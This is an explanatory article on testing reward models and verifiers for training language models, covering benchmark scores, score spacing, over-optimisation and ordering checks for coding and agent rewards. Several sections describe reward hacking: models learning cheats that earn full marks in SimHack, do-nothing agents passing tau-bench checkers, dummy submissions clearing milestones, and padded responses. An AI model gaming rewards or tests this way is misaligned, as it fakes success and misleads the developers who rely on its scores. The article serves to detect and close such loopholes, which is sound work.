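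A reward model with a good average score can still do poorly in one category. In Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picked the right response in 98.4% of groups that tested whether responses stayed on topic, but in only 66.3% of those that tested precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. No other leading model did better on precise instructions. For a developer who needs a language model to follow strict formats, the score on precise instructions is more useful than the average.

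### When the wrong answer is longer or better formatted

People and reward models often favour long, neatly formatted responses, and a language model can exploit this by padding its answers. To test for this bias, Liu and colleagues produced three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response has a more elaborate style than the wrong one in the easy comparisons, the same style in the normal ones, and a less elaborate style in the hard ones.

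The table includes an invented reward model that only counts words. The scores for the two newer Skywork models come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reproduces them from earlier work.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word counter | near 100% | about 50% | near 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
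| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The word counter averages about 50%, the same as guessing, although a language model trained on it would learn to ramble. The two can be told apart only by their separate scores. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of nearly 40 models in 2024, but it did slightly worse than guessing on hard comparisons, getting only 28.4% of them right in maths and 30.7% in code. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the right response is the plainer one.

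The newer models have improved mainly on the hard comparisons. The larger of the two V2 models in the table scores less than 2 points higher than the smaller one on easy comparisons, but more than 15 points higher on hard ones. It still scores 22 points lower when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The training data also matters. *Patterning in Practice* trained a 9-billion-parameter model on an older Skywork dataset, and it scored only 42.4% on hard comparisons.

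Neither RM-Bench nor RewardBench 2 has a category for flattery, but a designer could test for it in the same way. The designer would need a neutral version of each response and one that praises the user or agrees with a mistaken opinion in the prompt. The hard comparison would be between a neutral right answer and a flattering wrong one.

### From benchmark scores to better language models

A high score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model works in practice, and the early evidence was discouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *UXBench Pro* (2026) cites a similar finding for another benchmark, RMB: accuracy on preference pairs correlated only weakly with the quality of the resulting language model.

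The prediction is much better for best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and graded the selected responses. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average grade of its selected responses was 0.87. The reward models ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among a few leading candidates.

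In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a better benchmark score made little difference across much of the range. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard algorithm, and averaged its scores on nine tests. The average was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all brought it close to 60.3, the average for a comparable model trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Reward models with very low benchmark scores led to worse results.

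Some top-scoring reward models hardly improved the language models trained with them. This happened mostly when the reward model and the language model had different origins, for example when one started from Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the other from Tulu 3, a different model built on the same base. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

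Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call it strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07 and it rests on only four reward models. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, probably one for each model in each of maths, code and safety, and points from the same model are not independent. They also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code. They give a reason for this, but being able to choose between measures makes a high correlation easier to find.

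### Same ranking, different spacing

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the responses, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best one. Reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write.

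Suppose a language model gives a clear answer to a prompt 20% of the time and a vague one 80% of the time, and almost never writes nonsense. Two hypothetical reward models rank the three answers in the same order.

| Answer | How often the language model gives it | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Vague | 80% | 5 | 9.9 |
| Nonsense | almost never | 0 | 0 |

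Both reward models are 100% accurate and use the full range from 0 to 10, so putting them on a common scale would change nothing. Policy-gradient algorithms, the usual choice for language models, make a response more likely according to how far its score is above the language model's current average. The clear answer is 4 points above the average of 6 with model A, but only 0.08 above the average of 9.92 with model B. If the algorithm takes small steps of equal size, raising the share of clear answers by a given amount takes 50 times as many steps with model B.

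Razin and colleagues measure spacing by the variance of the scores over the language model's own responses, which here is 4 for model A and 0.0016 for model B. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times higher. The reverse case is also possible. A reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can still train quickly if it scores one good response far above all others. The proof of this second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and both results assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

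Which reward model is better also depends on the language model being trained. If a weaker language model wrote vague answers half the time and nonsense the other half, it would learn about twice as fast from model B as from model A, because B's scores for the two answers differ by 9.9 points and A's by only 5. No single leaderboard can therefore rank reward models for every use.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the language model they planned to improve. They made a sixth by squeezing the stand-in's scores closer together without changing their order. After putting the scores on the same scale, they used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

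| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed copy of the stand-in | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The stand-in itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

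The squeezed copy improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the stand-in, although the stand-in was also used to score the results. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the set included a reward model built to be accurate but to improve the language model slowly. Razin and colleagues note that other sets can show a different relationship.

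Multiplying all of model B's scores by 50 would not fix the problem in practice, because a real reward model's scores also vary for irrelevant reasons, such as wording, and the multiplication enlarges this noise too. If wording shifts the scores by 0.2 either way, it can reverse model B's gap of 0.1 but hardly affects model A's gap of 5. The GRPO algorithm also rescales the noise along with the gap, because it divides the differences between scores for the same prompt by their standard deviation.

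Kwok and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of attempts at computer tasks, then divided the average score gap between right and wrong attempts by the standard deviation of that gap. Moving from a one-level scale to 20 levels raised this ratio of spacing to noise only slightly, from 0.775 to 0.799, while the share of pairs in the right order rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

Before training a language model with a reward model, a developer can check how widely the reward model's scores are spread by sampling several responses per prompt from the language model, scoring them and calculating the variance for each prompt. This needs no human labels, but a large variance doesn't help if the reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order.

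### Does agreement with a stronger judge matter?

Many developers now use a language model as a verifier that checks each response against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for bad behaviour. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the weights are 10, 5 and −5 and a response meets the first and last criteria, its reward is (10 − 5)/15, or about 0.33.

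Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, studied whether a verifier that agrees better with stronger judges also trains a better language model. They screened 52 verifiers and chose 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. The stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, provided the reference verdicts for measuring agreement and graded the trained models on a separate set of questions.

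The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of hard and easier medical questions. F1 measures agreement on which criteria a response meets, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Verifier used in training | Agreement (F1) | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
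| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

The best result came from a verifier with below-average agreement. Qwen3 8B had the same agreement as Gemma 4 26B, but training with it ruined the model, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. Across all 12 verifiers, the correlation calculated from the published F1 values and scores is only about 0.15. Excluding Qwen3 8B raises it to about 0.58, but also excluding LFM2 24B lowers it to about 0.28. Agreement is mostly useful for identifying very bad verifiers, and including or excluding one or two of them can substantially change the correlation.

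Cheap verifiers did well in these experiments. Gemma 4 26B costs about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $133 with the more careful settings used for the reference verdicts. Averaged over all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best verifier in each comparison. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a model with any of the three reference judges, so the study cannot rule out that an expensive judge would have done better.

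The title is also too optimistic for small models. On the mixed medical questions, only three of the 11 verifiers raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score above its untrained 0.29, though nine raised its score on the hard questions alone. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat the runs in a controlled way, so gaps of a few hundredths may be due to chance. The graders are also language models, and any bias they share with a verifier would raise both the verifier's agreement with them and the trained model's score. Two human experts found no errors in 50 of Claude's verdicts, but that is a small sample.

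The study doesn't directly test rankings either. F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them, and GRPO compares the rewards of eight responses to the same prompt. A verifier that makes the same mistake about all eight responses has a lower F1 but leaves their order unchanged. A verifier that makes fewer mistakes, but makes them on heavily weighted criteria, may reverse the order. A measure of how often the verifier ranks the eight responses correctly might predict training better than F1, but Plesner and colleagues did not test one.

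### When the score rises and quality falls

If training continues long enough, the reward model's scores may keep rising while the responses get worse. This form of reward hacking is called over-optimisation. Plesner and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with establishing that it can happen. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a high-quality reward model in place of human raters, as Razin and colleagues later did.

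A reward model can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still be over-optimised. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's responses contains an exploit that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else, and that it ranks all other responses correctly. Its accuracy on random pairs of responses is about 99.8%. However, the chance that best-of-n selection picks an exploit grows with the number of responses, from about 1.6% with 16 to 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

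In reinforcement learning, the language model can learn to produce the exploit every time. Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty from the score, equal to a coefficient λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output distribution differs from the original model's. The policy that maximizes the penalized score multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales, as in the maximum-entropy update in test-driven training. If the exploit scores 2 points higher than all other responses, which score the same, its share grows from 0.1% to about 5% with λ = 0.5 and to about 75% with λ = 0.25. A larger λ limits the exploit more but also limits real improvements.

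In more recent experiments, Razin and colleagues compared longer training with a learned reward model to training on the stand-in's own scores. With the learned reward model, quality as measured by the stand-in levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on the public dataset but not on the language model's own responses tended to cause this. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but not the best responses.

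Plesner and colleagues used no effective KL penalty and did not test for reward hacking, but they found that responses grew longer. On legal and financial questions, the average length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run. The extra text may be useful detail or padding that earns reward, and there is not enough data to tell which.

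Common ways of reporting results can also hide over-optimisation. In their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues reported results for the best version of the language model saved during training, so any later decline would not show up. Developers can detect such a decline by scoring responses throughout training with a separate judge that isn't used in the reward. Testing the reward model on new comparisons of responses from the partly trained language model also helps, because the responses in a fixed benchmark may look less and less like the ones the reward model has to score as training continues.

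## Checking rewards for coding tasks with known cheats

For coding tasks, developers can often use tests instead of a reward model. A language model writes a program, the developer's software runs it on a set of inputs, and the reward depends on whether the outputs are correct. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, which gives 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The trajectory is the submitted program or, for an agent that works in many steps, everything it did up to the submission.

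A natural set of constraints for a coding reward uses four submissions per problem: a reference solution known to be correct, an empty submission, a wrong solution, and a known cheat that earns reward without solving the problem. The reference solution must score higher than the other three. Checking this takes four test runs per problem and no training.

Rewards of this kind take only a few values, so a faulty one rarely scores a cheat higher than the reference. More often it gives both full marks, which violates the constraint only if the constraint is strict.

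### Full marks for a cheat

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small language models on programming problems with a known loophole. Each problem has a set of true tests, typically dozens of them, and a weaker check that a program can pass without solving the problem. The reward is

reward = 0.5 (if the code compiles) + 3 (if it passes the true tests or the weaker check)

| Submission | True tests | Weaker check | Reward |
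|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | passes | not needed | 3.5 |
| Known cheat | fails | passes | 3.5 |
| Wrong solution that compiles | fails | fails | 0.5 |
| No code | fails | fails | 0 |

The reference solution scores higher than the wrong solution and the empty submission but ties with the cheat. The reward therefore satisfies a non-strict constraint but not a strict one.

The strict constraint gives the right answer here because the training algorithm reinforces equally rewarded programs equally. Deng and colleagues used GRPO, which scales rewards by their standard deviation, with 16 programs per problem by default. If one of the 16 is an honest solution, one is a cheat and 14 are wrong but compile, the average reward is 0.875, and the honest solution and the cheat both score about 2.6 standard deviations above it. On a harder problem with one cheat, 15 wrong programs and no honest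 solution, the cheat scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and training reinforces only the cheat.

The fault in this formula is visible in the word "or". In most real environments, the formula would mention only the true tests, and the loophole would be in how the software runs them. The formula alone may look fine, so a designer has to run the cheat through the complete scoring process.

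In a second environment, the weaker check runs only the examples in the problem statement. A genuine attempt at a solution that handles those examples but fails on unusual inputs also earns 3.5, so the wrong-solution constraint fails as well. Deng and colleagues label a program as a hack in this environment only if it passes all the examples and none of the other tests. Counting hacks would therefore miss many of the incorrect programs that earn full marks.

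### How soon will training find the cheat?

A failed constraint shows that the cheat pays, but not how long a model will take to discover it. SimHack is a simulator that predicts this before the training run starts. It predicts the onset of hacking, which Deng and colleagues define as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs are hacks. It works as follows:

1. Sample many programs for each problem from the untrained model, and record how often they are correct, hacks or neither.
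2. Using records of a few real training runs, fit a simple model of how rewarding one outcome changes these probabilities, both on the same problem and on others.
3. Simulate the planned run by taking the problems in their planned order, drawing outcomes at random and updating the probabilities after each step.
4. Repeat the simulation 100 times to get a range of onset times.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The plans differed in the order of the problems, the number of programs per problem and the learning rate. They also trained the larger model ten times under each plan. For comparison, they used five of those ten runs to predict the other five.

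| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across the eight plans | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for predicting early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator estimates the onset better than five real runs of the same plan because the onset varies so much between runs that five give a poor estimate. Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, which lowers their average errors. Probably no run under that plan reached the threshold, in which case the onset counts as the last step of training. Without this plan, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

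The last row scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, penalizing late predictions more than early ones. SimHack is hardly better than five real runs on this measure, which matters most to a developer who wants to stop training in time.

The ten small runs together took about 133 GPU hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. These figures exclude the first step, in which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 programs for each of 992 problems. That is about a million programs, roughly 20 times as many as a typical training run generates, although sampling alone takes less compute than training. They need to do this only once per starting model, and each further simulation takes almost no compute.

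An ordering test gives the same result whether a model tries the cheat once in ten programs or once in a million, but that frequency affects how soon training can reinforce the cheat. As with best-of-n selection, a rare exploit is more likely to turn up in a larger sample, and Deng and colleagues found that sampling more programs per problem can make cheating start earlier.

However, in their experiments, a model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the onset. The order of the problems also had a large effect on when the onset came. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end, where few honest solutions competed with the cheats. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four other orders, and in real training the onset came on average 96.6% later than with four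 standard ones. Before the onset, the models also wrote correct programs slightly more often, a relative gain of 4.7%.

Even if hacking starts later, the fault remains, because the cheat still earns 3.5. The method also needs a detector that can label hacks, and a developer who can recognise a cheat that well could try to close the loophole instead. Deng and colleagues answer that complex environments contain more loopholes than developers can fix, and that penalising detected hacks may teach models to hide them. This is a good reason to use SimHack on loopholes that are known but hard to close. SimHack doesn't help with exploits that the detector misses or that never appeared in the small model's runs.

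### Wrong programs that pass every test

A wrong program can tie with the reference even without a deliberate cheat if the tests are too easy. He et al. give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that follows each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which tend to be shallow, but far too slow when the tree is one long chain. It gets full marks if the tests don't include such a chain.

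HARDTESTGEN uses a language model to write harder tests. For each problem, the model writes some small inputs directly, along with code that generates larger random ones. It then describes several flawed programs, such as brute-force solutions or ones that ignore a special case, works out which inputs would make them fail, and writes code to generate those inputs. The expected outputs come from up to eight solutions written by people, and at least two of these must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

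He and colleagues compared these tests with those in TACO, an existing collection of programming problems, and used official verdicts to decide which programs were right. The table shows the share of accepted programs that were wrong. The figures are averages over four difficulty levels, except in the second row.

| Author of the programs | TACO's tests | HARDTESTGEN's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model | 39% | 21% |
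| The same model, hardest problems only | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 7% |
| People | 19% | 21% |

The new tests help most with programs by the weakest author, which He and colleagues attribute to inefficient programs. Among wrong programs, 30% of those by language models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 15% of those by people. Without the inputs aimed at flawed programs, 35% of the small model's accepted programs were wrong instead of 21%, while the share of correct programs that passed stayed at about 92%.

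For programs written by people, the new tests accepted slightly more wrong programs than TACO's tests did, but they passed 93% of correct programs, compared with 81% for TACO's. Wrongly rejecting a correct program also matters for training, because the program then earns the same reward as a failure. The constraint set should therefore include a correct solution that differs from the reference and require it to outscore the wrong one.

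Better tests modestly improved training. He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with the new ones, and evaluated it on 105 new problems. The untrained model solved 38.5% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the new ones. With ten attempts per problem, the model trained with TACO's tests solved 57.1% and the model trained with the new tests solved 64.8%, a difference of eight problems.

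### A dummy that reaches a milestone

Some coding tasks have no single right answer. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build models that predict outcomes from data, such as how badly a road is damaged. Language models generated 848 training tasks, each with its own dataset and four milestones named median, bronze, silver and gold. The reward gives up to 0.1 for reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for producing a valid file of predictions. Clearing the milestones adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, for a maximum of 1.

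Before training, an automatic check compares the milestones with each other and with a dummy submission of random predictions. If a higher score is better, it requires

gold > silver > bronze > median, and gold > dummy

and discards any task that fails. The first part catches tasks where a supposedly harder milestone is easier to reach. The second part compares the dummy only with the strictest milestone, so the dummy may still clear the weaker ones. Suppose a task measures accuracy and the four milestones are at 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.

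| Accuracy of the dummy | Milestones it clears | Does the task pass the check? | Reward for submitting the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | none | yes | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | median | yes | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | median and bronze | yes | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | all four | no | 1.0 |

Random guessing between two equally common answers achieves an accuracy of 0.50 on average, so the second row is quite plausible. An agent could then earn half the maximum reward without looking at the data, the same as an agent that had built a real model with an accuracy of 0.55.

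Requiring the median milestone to beat the dummy would fix this, and because the milestones are in order, the other three would then beat it too. The check already computes the numbers this needs. A single dummy may still score low by chance, because the datasets have only 50 to 200 examples. On a test set of 30 examples with two equally likely answers, random guessing gets at least 60% right about 18% of the time. Using the best score from several dummies would be safer.

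Even a dummy that clears no milestone earns 0.4, the same as an honest attempt that falls short of the median. Zhou and colleagues wanted to reward these first steps because agents learn slowly if nearly every attempt earns nothing. On 22 real competitions not used in training, the medal count rose from three to five for the smallest model, from four to five for the middle one and from three to six for the largest. These numbers are small, but they suggest that any faulty milestones did not stop the agents from improving.

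### Credit for doing nothing

For an agent that uses tools, the equivalent of an empty submission is to stop without taking any action. This can earn full marks on τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Its checker compares the final state of a database with the correct one and, on some tasks, checks for required text in the agent's messages. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a flight, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

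The fault also affects τ²-bench, a later version. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the τ²-bench checker on 146 airline and banking tasks. Besides the reference and the do-nothing agent, the tests included near misses, made by removing one step from the reference or slightly changing one value.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The do-nothing agent and all near misses fail | 89 |
| The do-nothing agent fails, but at least one near miss passes | 33 |
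| The do-nothing agent passes the database comparison | 24 |

On 23 of the last 24 tasks, nothing else counts towards the reward, so the do-nothing agent earns full reward. On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the checker catches only about half of the near misses. A test with only a reference and a do-nothing agent would have passed those tasks. *Anchor* (2026) ran that test on 300 purchasing tasks, and the reference earned full reward and the do-nothing agent earned zero on all of them. This rules out the τ-bench fault but doesn't show how the checker treats an order that is almost right.

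When the right outcome is to change nothing, a stricter comparison of databases can't distinguish a careful refusal from inaction, so the checker needs other evidence. In the customer-support tasks of *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of environments based on Indian office work, the agent must also submit a decision and a code for the reason, so an agent that refuses without reading the order can't pass. *Navital Gym* also tests simple agents that read nothing; the target is for these to solve at most 25% of tasks. On 50 payment tasks, two of these agents solved none and a third solved two. On a public set of tax tasks, however, an agent that read everything but made two mistakes scored 80%.

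*LegoEnv* (2026) applies similar tests to each part of a checker separately. Every condition that requires a change must fail in the starting state, hold after the reference solution, and fail when some step of the reference is missing. Every condition that protects existing data must hold both before and after the reference, and some state must violate it. These rules remove conditions that test nothing, but the remaining ones may still omit part of what the user asked for.

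### Checking the test submissions

Removing part of a correct solution is an easy way to produce a wrong one, but the result is not always wrong. Zhang and colleagues made 133 shortened or corrupted versions of the reference solutions to 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Of these, 34 still met every requirement, often because the missing part only printed a message or performed a check. The other ten exposed real faults in the tests. Damaging solutions automatically can produce many candidates with little effort, but someone has to inspect the ones that pass.

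The reference program may be faulty too. One task in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) asks an agent to reproduce a program that compares software version numbers. The supplied program is broken and always reports success. The checker rewards agreement with it, so a submission that always reports success earns full marks. A correct program would disagree whenever a comparison was false, and would probably lose the reward. Requiring a correct program to score higher than one that always gives the same answer would have revealed the problem.

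Some tests also give different results when nothing has changed. *CodeMidas* (2026) therefore runs the tests twice on the unfinished starting code, which must fail both times, and four times on the reference solution, which must pass every time. Then, before training begins, an agent looks for ways to recover the solution without doing the work, and a separate review checks what it finds. This supplies cheats that the designer may not have thought of.

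SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, handles ordinary wrong submissions well. On 138 of the 140 tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the reference always passed, and the empty submission and damaged versions of the reference always failed. Deliberate cheats are harder to catch. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) patched ten agent benchmarks. The known exploits then mostly failed, but a fresh search found new exploits on most of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. A designer who closes a loophole should therefore keep the old cheat in the constraint set and repeat the search on the patched version.

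## When the ordering, not the reward function, is at fault

When a reward function violates a required ordering, the reward function is normally considered wrong. This is fair when the ordering places a correct program above a known cheat, because nobody doubts which is better. But even a reward function that expresses exactly what people want would violate some orderings. People may have judged the behaviour by something other than its return, or no reward function of the chosen kind may be able to produce the ordering. In these cases, adjusting the reward function doesn't correct the problem and may make the reward function worse.

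### Two steps closer or two steps further away

Suppose an agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible and receives −1 per step, which expresses the task exactly. Two clips begin 5 steps from the goal. In one, the agent moves 2 steps closer, and in the other it moves 2 steps further away. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip, but both have a return of −2, so the reward function violates the constraint that the first clip must score higher.

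People seem to consider where a clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V be the highest expected return available from a state. In a deterministic world, where an action in a given state always has the same result,

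regret = V(start) − (return of the segment + V(end))

| Clip | Return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps closer | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 steps further away | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose the first clip 50% of the time if it uses returns, and about 98% of the time if it uses regret, with lower regret counting as better.

The true reward can also rank such a pair in the wrong order. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the first clip ends before any penalty for the crash.

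A designer who blames the reward function for the tie in the first example might add a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. The clips' returns become 4 and −2, so the constraint holds. But stepping away from the goal and back again now earns 1 in total, so the agent can earn more by repeating this indefinitely than by reaching the goal. Adding 1 for each step towards the goal and subtracting 1 for each step away also satisfies the constraint, and it is safe because it is potential-based shaping. The clips' returns are then 0 and −4, which are their regrets with the sign reversed. A designer who checks only this pair therefore can't tell the harmful repair from the safe one.

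### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people judge segments, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move of the van subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. The researchers explained the rewards as sums of money, so the participants knew the true reward function.

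Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Knox and colleagues discarded data from people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people, and then measured how well return and regret predicted those preferences.

| Basis of the prediction | Cross-entropy loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 50%) | 0.69 | 50% |
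| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts better, though both measures leave much of the variation unexplained, partly because each "same" answer from a participant adds at least 0.69 to the total loss whatever the model predicts. A second analysis isolates the effect of where a segment leads. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

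The game was small and deterministic, which made regret easy to calculate, and the result may not carry over to complex tasks. Even so, it casts doubt on the assumption that people compare segments by undiscounted return alone. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work on learning from preferences makes this assumption.

The difference also affects learned rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examined what happens when people judge by regret but the training method assumes they judge by return. The network then learns the optimal advantage, which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. In the example above, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. If the network learns the advantage exactly, using it as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. A learned reward can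 therefore pass a test on short clips that the true reward fails. Errors in the learned reward can still do harm, especially if they give a positive total to a loop that returns the agent to the same state.

### Asking a different question

The labels also depend on how the designer collects them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the delivery game to test whether they could change people's answers without changing the rewards. They compared each influenced group with a control group.

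| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's return or regret | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | significant | significant |
| Gave the same training, then switched to a new game | 10 | significant | none |
| Changed only the question | 9 | significant | small, not significant |

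The control question in the last experiment was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to judge by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. People's natural way of judging appears to be closer to regret, since in the new game untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted return.

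The displayed numbers influenced the participants in the first row, although nobody had told them to use the numbers. If labelers see the returns from the reward function under test, their labels will probably move towards that function's ranking, which would make the test circular.

Even careful labels on unfinished clips depend on what people expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. One clip scores −1 and ends at the left edge of a grid, while the other scores −2. Someone who believes the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first clip, while someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may prefer the second. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but at least one of them is wrong about the grid.

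Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling such choices with the bootstrapped return, which is the clip's return plus the person's estimate of the reward still to come. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this separates what people want from what they believe, even when the beliefs are wrong. A designer could adapt the idea by checking whether a reward function satisfies the constraints for at least one assignment of values to the states where the clips end. But if every clip ends in a different state, such values exist for any ordering without contradictions, so every reward function passes.

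### Playing both clips to the end

It is simpler to compare complete trajectories. Once an episode has ended, no more reward can follow, so V(end) is 0 and

regret = V(start) − return

Two complete trajectories that begin in the same state have the same V(start), so the one with less regret has the higher return. If both agents in the first example continue by the shortest route, one arrives after 5 steps with a return of −5, and the other after 9 steps with a return of −9. The regrets are still 0 and 4, but the returns also differ by 4, so the true reward function passes the test. A recording that stops after 1,000 steps is still a segment unless the task ends there.

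*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories for this reason. However, a preference between two long trajectories is harder to learn from because it shows little about which steps caused it. An ordering test requires only knowing which trajectory is better, but a designer who wants to repair a reward function that fails the test will still have to work out which steps matter.

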